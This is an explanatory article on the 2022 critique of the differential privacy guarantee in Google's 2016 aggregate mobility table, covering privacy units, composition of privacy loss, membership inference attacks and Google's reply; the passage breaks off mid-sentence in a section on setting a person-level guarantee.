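# Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) on differential privacy in Google's aggregate location data

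## The Google dataset and the privacy claim made for it

In 2019, Google and its academic partners stated a privacy guarantee for a dataset on the movements of 300 million people. The guarantee covers only one trip by one person in one week, so anyone who makes many different trips has much weaker protection than the published figures suggest.

Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), of Imperial College London's Computational Privacy Group, made this argument in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*. The paper is a comment, the format in which *Nature Communications* prints objections to its own articles. They were objecting to *Hierarchical organization of urban mobility and its connection with city livability* (2019), a study by Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues of how people move around cities. Six of the study's fourteen authors worked at Google. The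 journal published the comment on 10 January 2022 with a reply by Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022), which also describes step by step how Google prepared the data.

### The table of trips

Google built the dataset from the location data of people who had switched on Location History, an optional setting that records where a phone has been. It covers more than 300 million people worldwide during 2016. Software cut each person's GPS trace into trips, using signals such as how long the phone stayed in one place, and matched both ends of every trip to a cell of about 1.27 km² in a worldwide grid.

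For every week and every pair of areas A and B, Google counted the people who went from A to B at least once. Someone who made the trip on five mornings that week was counted once. The table of these counts is called an origin-destination matrix. The part for New York City alone has 6,213 areas and 110,798 connections between them.

To protect the people in the dataset, Google then added to each count a random number from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical, sharply peaked curve) with mean zero and scale 1/0.66, or about 1.5. After that it removed every count that was below 100 with the noise included. According to *New Insights into Human Mobility with Privacy Preserving Aggregation*, a post on Google's research blog (Sadilek and Dotiwalla, 2019), the company first used this approach in 2014.

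Bassolas and colleagues used the table to measure how much of each city's travel is between districts with similar levels of activity. They found that cities where this pattern is strong tend to have more public transport use, more walking, lower emissions per person and better health indicators.

### Differential privacy

Even a count of a hundred or more people can need protection. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) warn in *Anonymization*, a review that Houssiau and de Montjoye also co-wrote, that aggregate data "are not necessarily anonymous". Suppose that Google had published exact counts, and that 251 people went from A to B in some week. An attacker who already knew about 250 of them could work out by subtraction whether one more person had made the trip.

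Specialists call this a membership inference attack, an attempt to tell whether a given person's data went into a release. The attacker in the example has perfect knowledge, meaning they know everything about the dataset except whether it includes the target's record. Few real attackers know this much, but a defence that works against this attacker also works against anyone who knows less.

Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, limits what such an attacker can gain. It is a property of a randomised computation: adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Formally, a computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one unit and every set S of possible outputs,

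Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0, the output has the same probabilities with or without the unit, so nobody can learn anything about that unit from it. The factor e^ε is 1.93 at ε = 0.66, Google's figure, and about 1,100 at ε = 7. δ (delta) is a small amount by which the ε guarantee may fail.

By the usual yardsticks 0.66 is a good figure. NIST (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described ε of 1 or less as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. (It did so in a draft of what became *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).)

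The amount of noise a given ε requires depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one unit of data can change the published numbers in total. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise to each number from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the standard proof that this satisfies the definition with δ = 0. If the unit is one trip, the sensitivity is 1, because one trip adds at most one person to one count. The scale is then 1/0.66, the value Google used.

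The example of the 251 travellers shows why it works. The attacker knows that the true count is either 250 or 251, but sees only the noisy version. The Laplace curve falls by a factor of 1.93 with each whole step away from its centre, so a published number of 251 or higher is 1.93 times as likely with the target's trip as without it. A number of 250 or lower is 1.93 times as likely without the trip. Numbers between the two give weaker evidence, so the attacker never gets evidence stronger than a factor of 1.93.

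The noise added to protect privacy barely affects the data's usefulness to analysts. It changes half of the counts by about one person or less, and every published count is at least 100.

### One trip, one week or one person

The definition does not specify what "one unit of data" is. Whoever releases the data must choose this unit, called the privacy unit. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), a study of how organisations might document their use of differential privacy, lists a person, a household, a single event and one user's day among the possible units. NIST's draft calls the unit "in many ways" more important to real-world privacy than ε.

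An invented traveller, Marta, makes five different trips in a week: home to work, work to home, home to a clinic, the clinic to a pharmacy, and home to her sister's flat. If all five routes are busy enough to stay in the table, her trips raise five counts by one each.

Under trip-level protection, D₁ and D₂ differ by one of these trips. The guarantee hides whether Marta went from home to the clinic that week, in the sense that no output is more than 1.93 times as likely if she did than if she didn't. It hides each of the other four trips equally well, taken alone. But an attacker can look at all five counts together, and the weak evidence from each adds up. Trip-level protection is a form of event-level protection, which NIST's glossary defines by datasets that differ in one event, such as a single transaction. NIST's draft gives the example of taxi data, where event-level privacy protects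 one ride but not a passenger's usual destinations, such as home or work.

User-week protection treats Marta's whole week as the unit, so it compares a table containing all five of her trips with a table containing none. Removing her now changes the published numbers by five in total. If nobody in the data made more than five different trips in a week, the sensitivity would be 5, and noise of scale 1/0.66 would be too little for a guarantee of ε = 0.66. Marta also goes to work every week, and even with enough noise, a guarantee that applies to each week separately does not cover what an attacker can learn from a year of data.

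User-level protection closes that gap because it covers everything about Marta in the release. If she made the same five trips in each of the 52 weeks of 2016, she would add one to 260 counts, and the guarantee would have to hold when all 260 changed at once. This is the only level at which the bound applies directly to whether Marta is in the dataset.

An ε is therefore close to meaningless without a privacy unit. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of how to label differential privacy for outsiders, eight experts stressed that naming the unit clarifies the scope of the protection, and one said, "You should know who the guarantee applies to."

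### Where the 16% comes from

Bassolas and colleagues reported ε and also translated it into an attacker's gain over a random guess, which they put at "approximately 16%". Houssiau and colleagues write out the short derivation in their methods.

Start with an attacker who has no idea whether the target's data is in, and so puts the chance at 50%. The odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the release are the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier that release was with the target's data than without. Differential privacy caps this multiplier at e^ε. (The δ is so small here that it drops out.) If p is the attacker's final probability, then

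p / (1 − p) ≤ e^0.66 = 1.93, and so p ≤ e^0.66 / (1 + e^0.66) = 65.9%.

That is 15.9 percentage points above the 50% expected from random guessing, which rounds to the published 16%. Relative to that 50%, the attacker's confidence has risen by nearly a third.

The maximum also depends on the attacker's initial confidence. An attacker who starts at 10% can reach at most 17.7%. The attacker reaches the 65.9% maximum only when the noise happens to help.

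The arithmetic is right, but the cap of 1.93 holds only between datasets that differ by one unit of data. If that unit is a trip, an attacker can be at most 65.9% certain about a single trip. The limit is higher for a person who contributes many trips, and Houssiau and colleagues say the same attacker would likely be more than 90% certain about a typical user.

### Where δ comes from

The other parameter in the guarantee, δ = 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹, comes from the rule that removes small counts.

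If only Marta used a route in a given week, Google would have no count to publish without her data, and the route could not appear in the table. With her data the count is 1, and a rare, large draw of noise could lift it past 100. The route's appearance would then prove that somebody had made the trip. The definition needs the extra allowance because the probability of the route appearing without her data is zero, and no multiplier can raise zero to the positive probability of it appearing with her data.

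Wilson, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private SQL with Bounded User Contribution*, described a Google system that adds noise to counts and drops the small ones, and the 2022 reply cites their paper as the process it followed. They prove that a noisy count of a single person reaches a threshold τ with probability ½ · e^(−(τ−1)ε). Bassolas and colleagues state their δ in the article without deriving it, so what follows is a reconstruction and not their own working. With a threshold of 100 and ε = 0.66,

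δ = ½ · e^(−0.66 × 99) = ½ · e^(−65.34) = 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹.

The match holds to both published digits, so δ is the chance that a route used by one person gets into the table. That chance is negligible. Among a trillion such routes, the expected number to appear in the table would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The reconstruction also suggests that the guarantee's privacy unit was one user's contribution to a single count. The full formula in Wilson and colleagues includes the number of counts one user may affect, and it gives the published δ when that number is one. If a user could affect five counts, with the same noise on each, δ would be about five times as large, though the difference has no practical importance at this scale.

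People at Google knew that this was not the same as protecting a user. Wilson and colleagues posted their paper in September 2019, a month before the city study appeared, and Bryant Gipson of Google co-wrote both. They warn that when one person contributes to many counts, noise suited to a single count is too small to protect that person.

### What "included" meant

In their article, Bassolas and colleagues called their privacy guarantee "very strong". They explained it using the example of an attacker who wants to know "whether a user was included", but did not specify what the user was included in.

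Other descriptions of the same data do not remove the doubt. On Google's blog, three weeks later, Sadilek and Dotiwalla wrote that the aim was to ensure that "no individual user's journey can be identified", which is closer to a promise about trips. Damien Desfontaines co-authored the Wilson paper, and the blog post credits him as a collaborator on the city study. In the entry for this dataset in his *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, he writes that the original paper did not explicitly give the privacy unit, and that readers could have thought the protection was user-level.

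Houssiau and colleagues took "included" to mean included in the dataset. When they quote the 16% claim in their abstract, they add in square brackets that the attacker is trying to infer "if a user is in the dataset". This is the natural reading, since the standard attack tries to determine whether a person is in the dataset. On that reading, the 16% holds only if nobody contributed more than one trip, and Imperial College London's notice of the paper calls Google's guarantees incorrect. The sentence printed in 2019 also allows "included" to mean included in one count, the number of people who went from A to B in a particular week. On that reading, the 16% is correct as it stands, and Google later said that this was the intended unit.

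## Working out the privacy loss for a whole person

Houssiau and colleagues first checked whether each person could have contributed only one trip to the data, as the 16% figure would require. They then added up the privacy loss for someone who makes many trips and ran the attack to measure how often it succeeds.

### How many trips each person contributed

The 2019 article does not give the number of trips per user, so Houssiau and colleagues inferred what they could from the size of Atlanta's network. Bassolas and colleagues report 46,333 links between areas of the city. Each link has a count of at least 100, so the table contains at least 4.6 million contributions. If each person contributed only one trip, more than 90% of Atlanta's roughly 5 million inhabitants would have to be in the data. Houssiau and colleagues find this unlikely, since Google Maps is the main navigation app for only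 67% of people with mobile phones in the US.

The argument is reasonable, but it has gaps. The same calculation for New York gives 11.1 million contributions from almost 20 million people, which would not rule out one trip each. The counts also include visitors. The article does not make clear whether Atlanta's links come from one week or from the whole of 2016. *Uncovering the socioeconomic facets of human mobility* (Barbosa, Hazarie and colleagues, 2021), a related study with several of the same authors, used Google's total flows for that year. If the Atlanta network also pools 52 weeks, about 89,000 people making one trip a week could supply all 4.6 million contributions. Each person would still have contributed 52 trips to the dataset, but only one in any week.

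In the end the estimate was not needed. Houssiau and colleagues report that the researchers behind the city study later confirmed that each user contributes a weekly list of trips, with repeats left out. Anyone who travels to work and back therefore contributes at least two trips a week.

### Adding up the loss

If a person's trips raise several counts, the attacker can combine the evidence from all of them. Google drew the noise for each count separately, so the probabilities multiply, and so do the factors that limit them. Two counts allow a factor of 1.93 × 1.93, three allow 1.93 × 1.93 × 1.93, and so on. Multiplying the factors means adding the exponents, so a person with k unique trips has a total privacy loss of

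ε_total = k × 0.66.

This is the simplest form of composition, the rule for adding up the privacy loss from several releases about the same person. For Marta, the invented traveller with five trips in a week, the total is 3.3 and the factor is about 27. An attacker who starts out 50% certain that her week is in the table could become up to 96.4% certain. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023) points out that when each trip is protected separately, people who travel more get less protection from the same release.

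Houssiau and colleagues wanted a figure that would hold for any user, so they assumed that nobody makes more than 70 unique trips a week, or ten a day. That gives

- 70 × 0.66 = 46.2 for one week
- 52 × 46.2 = 2,402.4 for the year.

Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye compare the weekly figure, ε = 46.2, with values in the literature, which range from 0.01 to 7. At ε = 46.2, the release can be up to about 10²⁰ times as likely with the person's data as without it, a limit too high to rule out anything an attacker would care about.

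These totals are worst-case bounds, and nobody measured a leak of that size. The 70 trips are an assumption (a courier might make more, most people fewer), and the sum counts every one as a trip on a published route. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that simple addition gives the exact bound for Laplace noise if the bound must hold for every possible output. But the loss reaches this bound only if the noise on all k counts falls on the same side, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, or less than one in 10²¹ for 70 trips.

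The expected privacy loss for one count that includes the target is ε + e^(−ε) − 1, or 0.177 when ε is 0.66. Over 70 counts, this adds up to 12.4, roughly a quarter of the worst case. That is still strong evidence, corresponding to odds of about 240,000 to 1.

### Whether a tighter bound would help

Houssiau and colleagues used the crudest composition rule, although more refined ones exist. They explain briefly that better bounds need a larger δ, and that in this case an acceptable ε would need a δ so large that the guarantee would be meaningless.

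The paper they cite for composition makes it possible to check this. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, worked out how far privacy can degrade over k releases if a small extra failure allowance δ′ is acceptable. The version of their formula that applies here is

ε_total = k · ε · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) + ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)).

With k = 70, ε = 0.66 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the first term is 14.7 and the second 26.5, for a total of 41.2, a small improvement on 46.2. This formula simplifies an exact theorem, which gives about 34.3 at almost the same δ′. The permitted factor is still around 800 trillion.

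Under the exact theorem, δ′ would have to be about 0.9 to bring the weekly total down to 6.6, just inside the conventional range that Houssiau and colleagues quote. At δ′ = 1 the definition permits publishing everybody's raw data, so they were right about this.

Over a full year, the refined rule reduces the total privacy loss by a larger proportion, because its second term grows only with the square root of the number of trips. For 3,640 trips, the closed formula gives about 956, compared with 2,402.4 by addition, but both values are too high to give a person any protection.

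A very large ε shows that the formal guarantee is meaningless, but not that the data leak information. Gadotti and colleagues likewise note in their review that releases without a meaningful formal guarantee are not necessarily vulnerable in practice. Houssiau and colleagues therefore had to run an attack to find out how well an attacker would do.

### The attack

*Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) was the first study of membership inference on aggregate location data. Its attacker had limited knowledge and trained a machine-learning classifier to guess whether the target was in the data. Houssiau and colleagues instead used the perfect-knowledge attacker assumed in the 16% claim, who knows the target's trips and needs no training.

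Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye used mobile phone records, which give the time and the nearest antenna. They assigned each person to the location that person used most in each hour, and counted a trip whenever the location changed from one hour to the next. They then followed Google's procedure to count the trips, add noise and drop small counts.

The attacker subtracts everyone else's counts from the published table. The remainder is noise, plus one on each of the target's routes if the target is in the data. The attacker then uses a likelihood-ratio test, which works out how likely that remainder is with and without the target in the data and chooses the case in which it is more likely.

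A remainder of 1 or more is 1.93 times as likely if Marta is in the data, and a remainder of 0 or less is 1.93 times as likely if she is not. If she has three routes and the subtraction leaves 1.8, −0.4 and 2.1, the negative remainder cancels one of the positive ones, leaving the attacker with a factor of 1.93. The attacker then answers that she is in the data, with 65.9% confidence. If all three remainders had been 1 or more, the confidence would have been 87.9%.

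For every number of trips from 0 to 70, Houssiau and colleagues picked one person with exactly that many, ran the test 10,000 times and recorded how often the attacker was right. At three trips the accuracy was 70.5%, above the 65.9% maximum under the 2019 claim. One author's Google Maps Timeline showed 39 trips in a week, 32 of them unique, and with 32 trips the attacker was right 95.4% of the time.

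### Rebuilding the curve

The attack reduces to a problem about noise, so a reader can check these accuracies without location data. The reconstruction below uses ε and the number of trips.

With one trip, the best rule is to answer "in" if the remainder is above one half. When the target is in, that answer is wrong only if the noise falls below −0.5, which has a probability of ½e^(−0.33), or 35.9%. The error is the same when the target is out. The accuracy is therefore

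1 − ½e^(−0.33) = 64.1%.

This is a little below 65.9% because the remainder sometimes lands between 0 and 1, where the evidence is weaker.

A second trip raises the attacker's accuracy surprisingly little, to 65.6%, because about a quarter of the time one count points to presence as strongly as it can and the other points just as strongly to absence, so the attacker can only guess at random. A third trip removes most of these ties and raises the accuracy to 70.7%.

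For larger numbers an approximation is enough. Each count contributes evidence with an average of 0.177 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.579. Over k counts the average grows in proportion to k, but the standard deviation only in proportion to √k. The attacker is right when the total has the correct sign, and the probability of that is roughly

Φ(0.306 · √k),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 0.306 is 0.177 divided by 0.579.

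| Unique trips on published routes | Total ε by addition | Highest possible certainty | Average accuracy, rebuilt | Accuracy in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 65.9% | 64.1% | |
| 2 | 1.32 | 78.9% | 65.6% | |
| 3 | 1.98 | 87.9% | 70.7% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 6.6 | 99.9% | 83% | |
| 20 | 13.2 | over 99.99% | 91% | |
| 32 | 21.1 | over 99.99% | 96% | 95.4% |

The rebuilt figures agree closely with the published ones. At three trips, the difference is well within the random variation of 10,000 runs. At 32 trips, the approximation is slightly too high because the evidence is skewed, and correcting for the skew gives 95.5%.

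The table also separates an attacker's greatest possible certainty from how often the attacker is right on average. The 2019 claim is about the first, and the attack measures the second. The claim cannot hold for a whole person once the average exceeds 65.9%, as it does at three trips, but it already fails at two. When a person with two trips is in the data, both remainders are 1 or more a quarter of the time, and the attacker is then 78.9% certain.

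The curve can be derived from ε and the number of trips, so the dataset hardly matters. Phone records from another country, or an invented population, would give almost the same result as long as the routes stayed in the table. This makes the finding easier to trust, because the raw phone records are confidential and Houssiau and colleagues offer only a synthetic substitute on request. However, running the attack on real people's movements also adds less than it might seem to. The test confirms the arithmetic, but the attack's accuracy for a Google user depends on how many of that user's trips are in Google's table, which can't be determined from the phone records.

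### Trips that never reach the table

This attacker learns almost nothing from a route that Google withheld for its small count, unless the count was close to the threshold of 100. If 40 other people went from Marta's home area to the clinic, the route would almost certainly be missing from the table with or without her, because the noise is very unlikely to raise the count to 100. If 99 others made the trip, the route would appear half the time with Marta and about a quarter of the time without her, so its presence or absence would be weak evidence of whether she went.

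The k in the formula should therefore count only trips on published routes. Houssiau and colleagues do not report how many of the author's 32 trips would qualify. Their procedure includes the threshold, but the published accuracies match a calculation that counts every trip, so suppression probably played little or no part in the test.

The 95.4% accuracy would fall to about 89% if only half of the author's unique trips were on routes busy enough to publish, and to about 81% if only a quarter were. Both figures are still far above the 65.9% limit, which the attacker would pass with three of the 32 trips.

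The claim that an attacker would likely be more than 90% certain about "a typical user" has weaker support. The formula gives 90% certainty at about 18 unique trips on published routes in a single week. The evidence that people make that many is one week of one researcher's trips, and Bassolas and colleagues do not report an average for Google's users.

The case is stronger over the whole year, which the attack did not cover. Google added fresh noise every week, so a commuter who contributes only the trips to and from work adds two more counts each week. If both routes stay in the table and the attacker knows about them, the accuracy reaches 90% after about nine weeks and about 99.9% after 52.

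## Google's reply and how realistic the attacker is

In their reply, Bassolas and colleagues concede the critics' main point, that the 16% figure does not hold for the entire dataset. They write that the critics "correctly hypothesize" this and that they themselves "should have been more specific". But they argue that the real protection is stronger than the critics' analysis suggests, because of how Google counted trips, how large its grid cells are and how little a real attacker would know.

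### A guarantee for one route in one week

Bassolas and colleagues explain that ε = 0.66 applies "per metric", meaning to one route in one week, as the noise scale and the published δ had already suggested. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics.

The clarified claim is still a little too strong. Bassolas and colleagues now say that an attacker who knows everything about everyone except user U can become at most 16% more certain that U went from A to B in a given week. This limit holds if the attacker looks only at the count for that route, but the attacker has the whole table, and trips come in sequences. Suppose the attacker knows that Marta, the invented traveller, always goes on from the clinic to the pharmacy. Two counts then provide evidence about whether she went to the clinic, so an attacker who was 50% certain that she did could become 78.9% certain about that single trip.

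Gadotti and colleagues make a similar point about a variant of differential privacy that protects each attribute of a person separately. They say its guarantees may mean little if the attributes are strongly correlated, such as the places in someone's location history.

Desfontaines, who worked on differential privacy at Google, treats the exchange as a matter of clarity and, in his list of deployments, credits the reply with making the guarantee "more explicit". His verdict is milder than Imperial College London's, and fair given the ambiguous wording of 2019. But his entry gives only the ε of 0.66 and no total for a person's week or year, so readers still have to work out what the guarantee means for an individual.

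### Repeated trips and grid cells

Bassolas and colleagues say that Google counted each person at most once per route per week, so the author with 39 trips would have contributed less than the critics assumed. This misreads the critique, because Houssiau and colleagues had already removed the seven repeats and based the 95.4% accuracy on the remaining 32 trips. Their calculation of the weekly total also assumes one contribution per count.

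The objection about geography is stronger. Bassolas and colleagues say that the critics assumed exact locations, whereas Google's areas are about 1.3 km² each. If Marta's clinic and pharmacy are on the same street, they probably fall in one cell, and her walk between them no longer counts as a trip from one area to another. A list of trips between addresses will therefore usually get shorter when it is mapped onto Google's grid.

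Neither side reports how many of the author's 32 trips would remain. If only ten were left, all on published routes, the attacker would still be right about 83% of the time, and average accuracy stays above the 65.9% limit down to three trips. Larger cells also put more people on each route, so more of a person's trips clear the threshold of 100 and enter the table, an effect that Bassolas and colleagues leave out. The attack did not use exact locations either, since the phone records give only the nearest antenna.

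### Perfect knowledge

Bassolas and colleagues end their reply by calling membership inference with perfect knowledge "unrealistic in practice" and standing by their claim that the dataset is "anonymous for all practical purposes". Houssiau and colleagues had granted much of this in their comment, calling the attacker "probably not realistic" when a company shares aggregate data with trusted researchers.

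The 16% figure also assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge, so Bassolas and colleagues can't rely on it while rejecting that attacker to dismiss the 95.4% figure for a whole person. If nobody has perfect knowledge, neither figure describes the risk that a Google user faced, and the claim of practical anonymity needs separate evidence. In their reply, they cite the high level of aggregation and add that nobody manually inspected any individual's data. The second point concerns Google's handling of the raw data and has no bearing on what a recipient could infer from the table.

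Some organisations know a lot about other people's movements. Pyrgelis and colleagues give the example of a phone company that knows its customers' locations from its masts and wants to find out who is in a dataset someone else has published. Such a company would know much less than the attacker in the 16% claim, because it would have no records of other networks' customers and wouldn't know which of its own had switched on Location History.

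### Attackers who know less

In their 2017 attack, Pyrgelis and colleagues gave the attacker either the real movements of a sample of people, including the target, or past tables labeled by whether they included the target. With the movement data, the attack reached an AUC of up to 0.83 on groups of 100 people. AUC is the probability that the attack, given one table with the target and one without, correctly tells which is which, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

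Few attackers have thousands of strangers' movements to train on, and companies have used this to dismiss the risk. In *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024), Guan, Guépin, de Montjoye (one of the three critics) and colleagues describe an attack that doesn't need this data. The attacker knows only some of the places the target visited and when, and trains on made-up movements for everyone else.

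The attacker uses the published table to estimate how popular each place is, how busy each hour is and how many visits an average person makes, correcting for noise and missing small counts. From these estimates, the attacker generates 5,000 synthetic people, each with a number of visits, a starting place and a cluster of neighbouring places from which the visits are drawn. The attacker builds 400 practice tables from these people, adds the target's known visits to half of them, and applies the same privacy protection that the publisher used. The attacker then trains a simple classifier, logistic regression, to tell the two halves apart. The practice tables come in pairs that differ in one person and share the same noise, which helps the classifier find the target's effect among thousands of irrelevant counts.

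Guan and colleagues tested this on two datasets. One contained a month of phone records for about 11,000 people in a Latin American city, with hourly counts for about 500 antenna areas. The other contained a week of tweets by 4,840 people around Milan, with hourly counts for 100 areas. Each published table covered 1,000 people, and the attack targeted 50 people in each dataset.

| Protection | What the attacker knew about the target | AUC |
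|---|---|---|
| None | All visits | 0.99 on both datasets |
| Event-level, ε = 1 | All visits | At least 0.9 on both datasets |
| Event-level, ε = 1, and counts of 1 or less removed | A random 10% of visits | 0.84 on the phone data |
| User-day, ε of 1 or less | All visits | Below 0.55 on both datasets |

The attack worked almost as well with invented people as the older method did with thousands of real traces. In every test with differential privacy, its AUC came within 0.06 of the older method's.

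On the phone data, the attack's AUC stayed at 0.9 or more for any noise scale up to 2. Google's scale was about 1.5, so noise of that size would not have stopped the attack on those tables. User-day protection stopped the attack because this protection needs far more noise. Guan and colleagues capped each phone user at 20 visits a day, which at ε = 1 gives a scale of 20, about 13 times Google's.

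The AUC makes the attack look somewhat better than it would be in use. At event-level ε = 1, the attacker gave the right answer 91% of the time on the phone data but only 59% on the tweets, despite the high AUC on both. The attack ranked the Milan tables well but evidently put the cut-off between "in" and "out" in the wrong place, and an attacker judging a single table needs that cut-off to be right.

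### Would it work on Google's table?

These results show that an attacker can succeed without perfect knowledge, but they leave open whether one could succeed against Google's table, which differs in ways that mostly help protect the people in it.

The size of the counts matters most. When a table covers 1,000 people spread over hundreds of places and hours, most counts are tiny and one extra person stands out. Every count in Google's table is at least 100, which makes one extra person harder to detect. An attacker who doesn't know who the other travellers are has to predict how many there are, and that number varies by chance.

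A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Assume that the attacker knows the average number of travellers on each of the target's routes, that this average is 100, and that the actual number varies as it would if people decided independently. The variance is then 100, to which Google's noise adds 4.6, so the standard deviation σ is about 10.2. If the attacker compares the total on k routes with its expected value, the accuracy is about

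Φ(√k / 2σ).

For 32 routes this gives 61% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for the attacker with perfect knowledge. On routes with 1,000 travellers it gives 54%. If the attacker knows the movements of half of the other 100 travellers, accuracy is about 65%, and if the attacker knows those of nine in ten, it is about 77%. Real travel also varies with weather and holidays, which makes prediction harder. More weeks of data would help this attacker less than one with perfect knowledge, because many of the same people use a route every week and the uncertainty about them does not average out.

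Without Google's noise, the 61% would hardly change. The number of people on each route provides most of the protection against an ordinary attacker, and the noise matters mainly against someone who already knows almost everyone on the route. Bassolas and colleagues may therefore be right that the table is safe in practice, though not because ε is 0.66.

Guan and colleagues tested groups of up to 3,000 people. On phone data with counts of 1 or less removed, the AUC fell slowly, from 0.976 at 1,000 people to 0.938 at 3,000. This is weak evidence about the AUC in a dataset of 300 million people.

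Google's table also holds weekly counts of routes, while theirs held hourly counts of visits. An attacker on a weekly table doesn't need to know the hours of the target's visits, which matters because their attack fell below an AUC of 0.6 when the attacker knew the places but not the hours. But a weekly table contains much less about each person. Five days of commuting add to only two counts, while an hourly table can record every stop. The method for inventing people would also need changes, since it draws visits one by one and does not link them into trips.

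A threshold's protection depends on the share of a person's trips it removes, and Google's threshold of 100 in a huge dataset may remove a smaller share than a threshold of 5 in a small one. In the tests, removing counts of 5 or less was enough to push the AUC below 0.55, but in tables of 1,000 people it also deleted 99% of the non-zero cells. Guan and colleagues remark that this may destroy nearly all of the data's usefulness. Google's threshold left 110,798 connections in New York alone. It protects people on rare routes very well but does little for someone whose trips follow busy ones.

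### Newer attacks

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker may have used a poor method. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (Liu, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in earlier work on location tables with differential privacy. Neural networks trained as attackers did worse than the best attack possible in theory, even when they had everyone else's data. The networks had learned to add up the target's counts and compare the total with a cut-off. That is the best rule for Gaussian noise, but with Laplace noise, which Google used, it is better to assess each count separately and then combine the results. With much more training data, the networks learned the better rule.

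With perfect knowledge and 32 trips, adding up the counts would give an accuracy of about 91% under Google's noise. Houssiau and colleagues reached 95.4% with a test that weighs each count separately. Guan and colleagues' logistic regression also works from a weighted sum, so their figures for Laplace noise may be too low.

Other researchers have tried to recover whole journeys from aggregate counts. One such attack, from 2017, was originally tested on private commercial data. *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2024) rebuilt it and made it more accurate on two open datasets. This supports the general warning that aggregation alone is not anonymisation, but the paper doesn't test the attack on a table with Google's combination of noise and threshold.

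Research from 2025 and 2026 has looked more at other kinds of data. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) tried to infer a sensitive attribute of a target from US census tables that contained fewer published counts than people. When restricted to high-confidence guesses, their attack found 14% of the true cases with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. An average over all targets can hide people as exposed as these. The same could be true of a mobility table, where someone with many regular trips on busy routes is easier to detect than most.

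Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, gave their attacker a model of how people's characteristics depend on each other. On five standard test populations, this attack beat methods that treat each characteristic separately. They did not use location data, but movements also have many such dependencies, as with Marta's trips to the clinic and the pharmacy.

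Finding out where a target goes is also becoming easier. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) describes how AI agents can identify people in individual-level movement records, a task that used to take experts hours. That attack needs a separate record for each person, which Google's table does not contain, but it could supply the list of routes that an attacker needs to attack a table of counts.

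### What a large ε shows

Gadotti and colleagues' review, which all three critics co-wrote, is more moderate about large values of ε than the 2022 comment might suggest. By its reasoning, a weekly total ε of 46.2 permits devastating attacks but does not mean that any exist. Gadotti and colleagues even ask whether the focus on formal guarantees is justified if real releases can rarely meet a meaningful one.

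The review places this within an older disagreement between people who want definitions of privacy that hold whatever the attacker knows and wherever the data go, and people who think anonymity depends on the setting, including contracts and access controls. European data protection law leans towards the second view, because its test is which means of identifying a person are "reasonably likely to be used". Under that test, Google's phrase "for all practical purposes" has a reasonable basis, since the table went to research partners and the number of people on each route makes most attacks hard.

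But a claim of that kind depends on evidence about attacks. Gadotti and colleagues conclude that anyone who releases data with a large ε should test the data against known and new attacks. They also warn that event-level protection alone cannot establish that data are anonymous.

By 2024 they knew of only two studies that had tested real deployments of differential privacy in this way. One found that Apple's system for collecting data from phones and computers could reveal sensitive facts such as a user's political orientation. The other found that a reconstruction attack that had worked on the 2010 US census would fail against the 2020 census, although its authors could not rule out other attacks. Neither study examined Google's mobility table. Google is in the best position to run such a test, because checking an attacker's guesses requires knowing whose trips are in the data.

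## Setting and stating a guarantee that covers the person

Google could have designed the table so that the formal guarantee covered a person, instead of relying on attack tests. It had the method by 2019, when Wilson and colleagues described it. Applying it to the weekly table takes five steps: choosing the privacy unit, capping each person's trips, scaling the noise to the cap, raising the suppression threshold and totaling the privacy loss over time.

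### Rebuilding the weekly table

For a table of weekly counts, a person's week is a natural unit for the guarantee to cover. If the guarantee covers that unit and ε stays at 0.66, an attacker can be at most 65.9% certain about whether Marta's week is in the data at all.

Without a limit on the number of trips per person, no finite amount of noise would be enough for the guarantee. Contribution bounding sets that limit by randomly selecting at most T of each person's unique trips and discarding the rest before counting. With T = 10, it keeps all five of Marta's trips and ten of the researcher's 32.

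Removing one person now changes the counts by at most T in total, so the Laplace noise must have a scale of T/0.66, which gives a standard deviation of √2 · T/0.66.

| Cap on trips per person per week | Noise scale | Standard deviation | Threshold needed for δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | about 17 |
| 10 | 15 | 21 | about 200 |
| 70 | 106 | 150 | about 1,600 |

Google's published counts start at 100. With Laplace noise and a cap of 10 trips per person, the typical error on a count of 100 would be about a fifth of the count. With a cap of 70, the most trips Houssiau and colleagues thought anyone would make, the typical error would be larger than the count. Gaussian noise is smaller at high caps because it grows only with the square root of the cap. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula gives a standard deviation of about 61 for 70 trips, which is still large for a count of 100.

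The threshold has to rise with the noise. If one person is the only user of T routes, the chance that at least one of them appears is at most about

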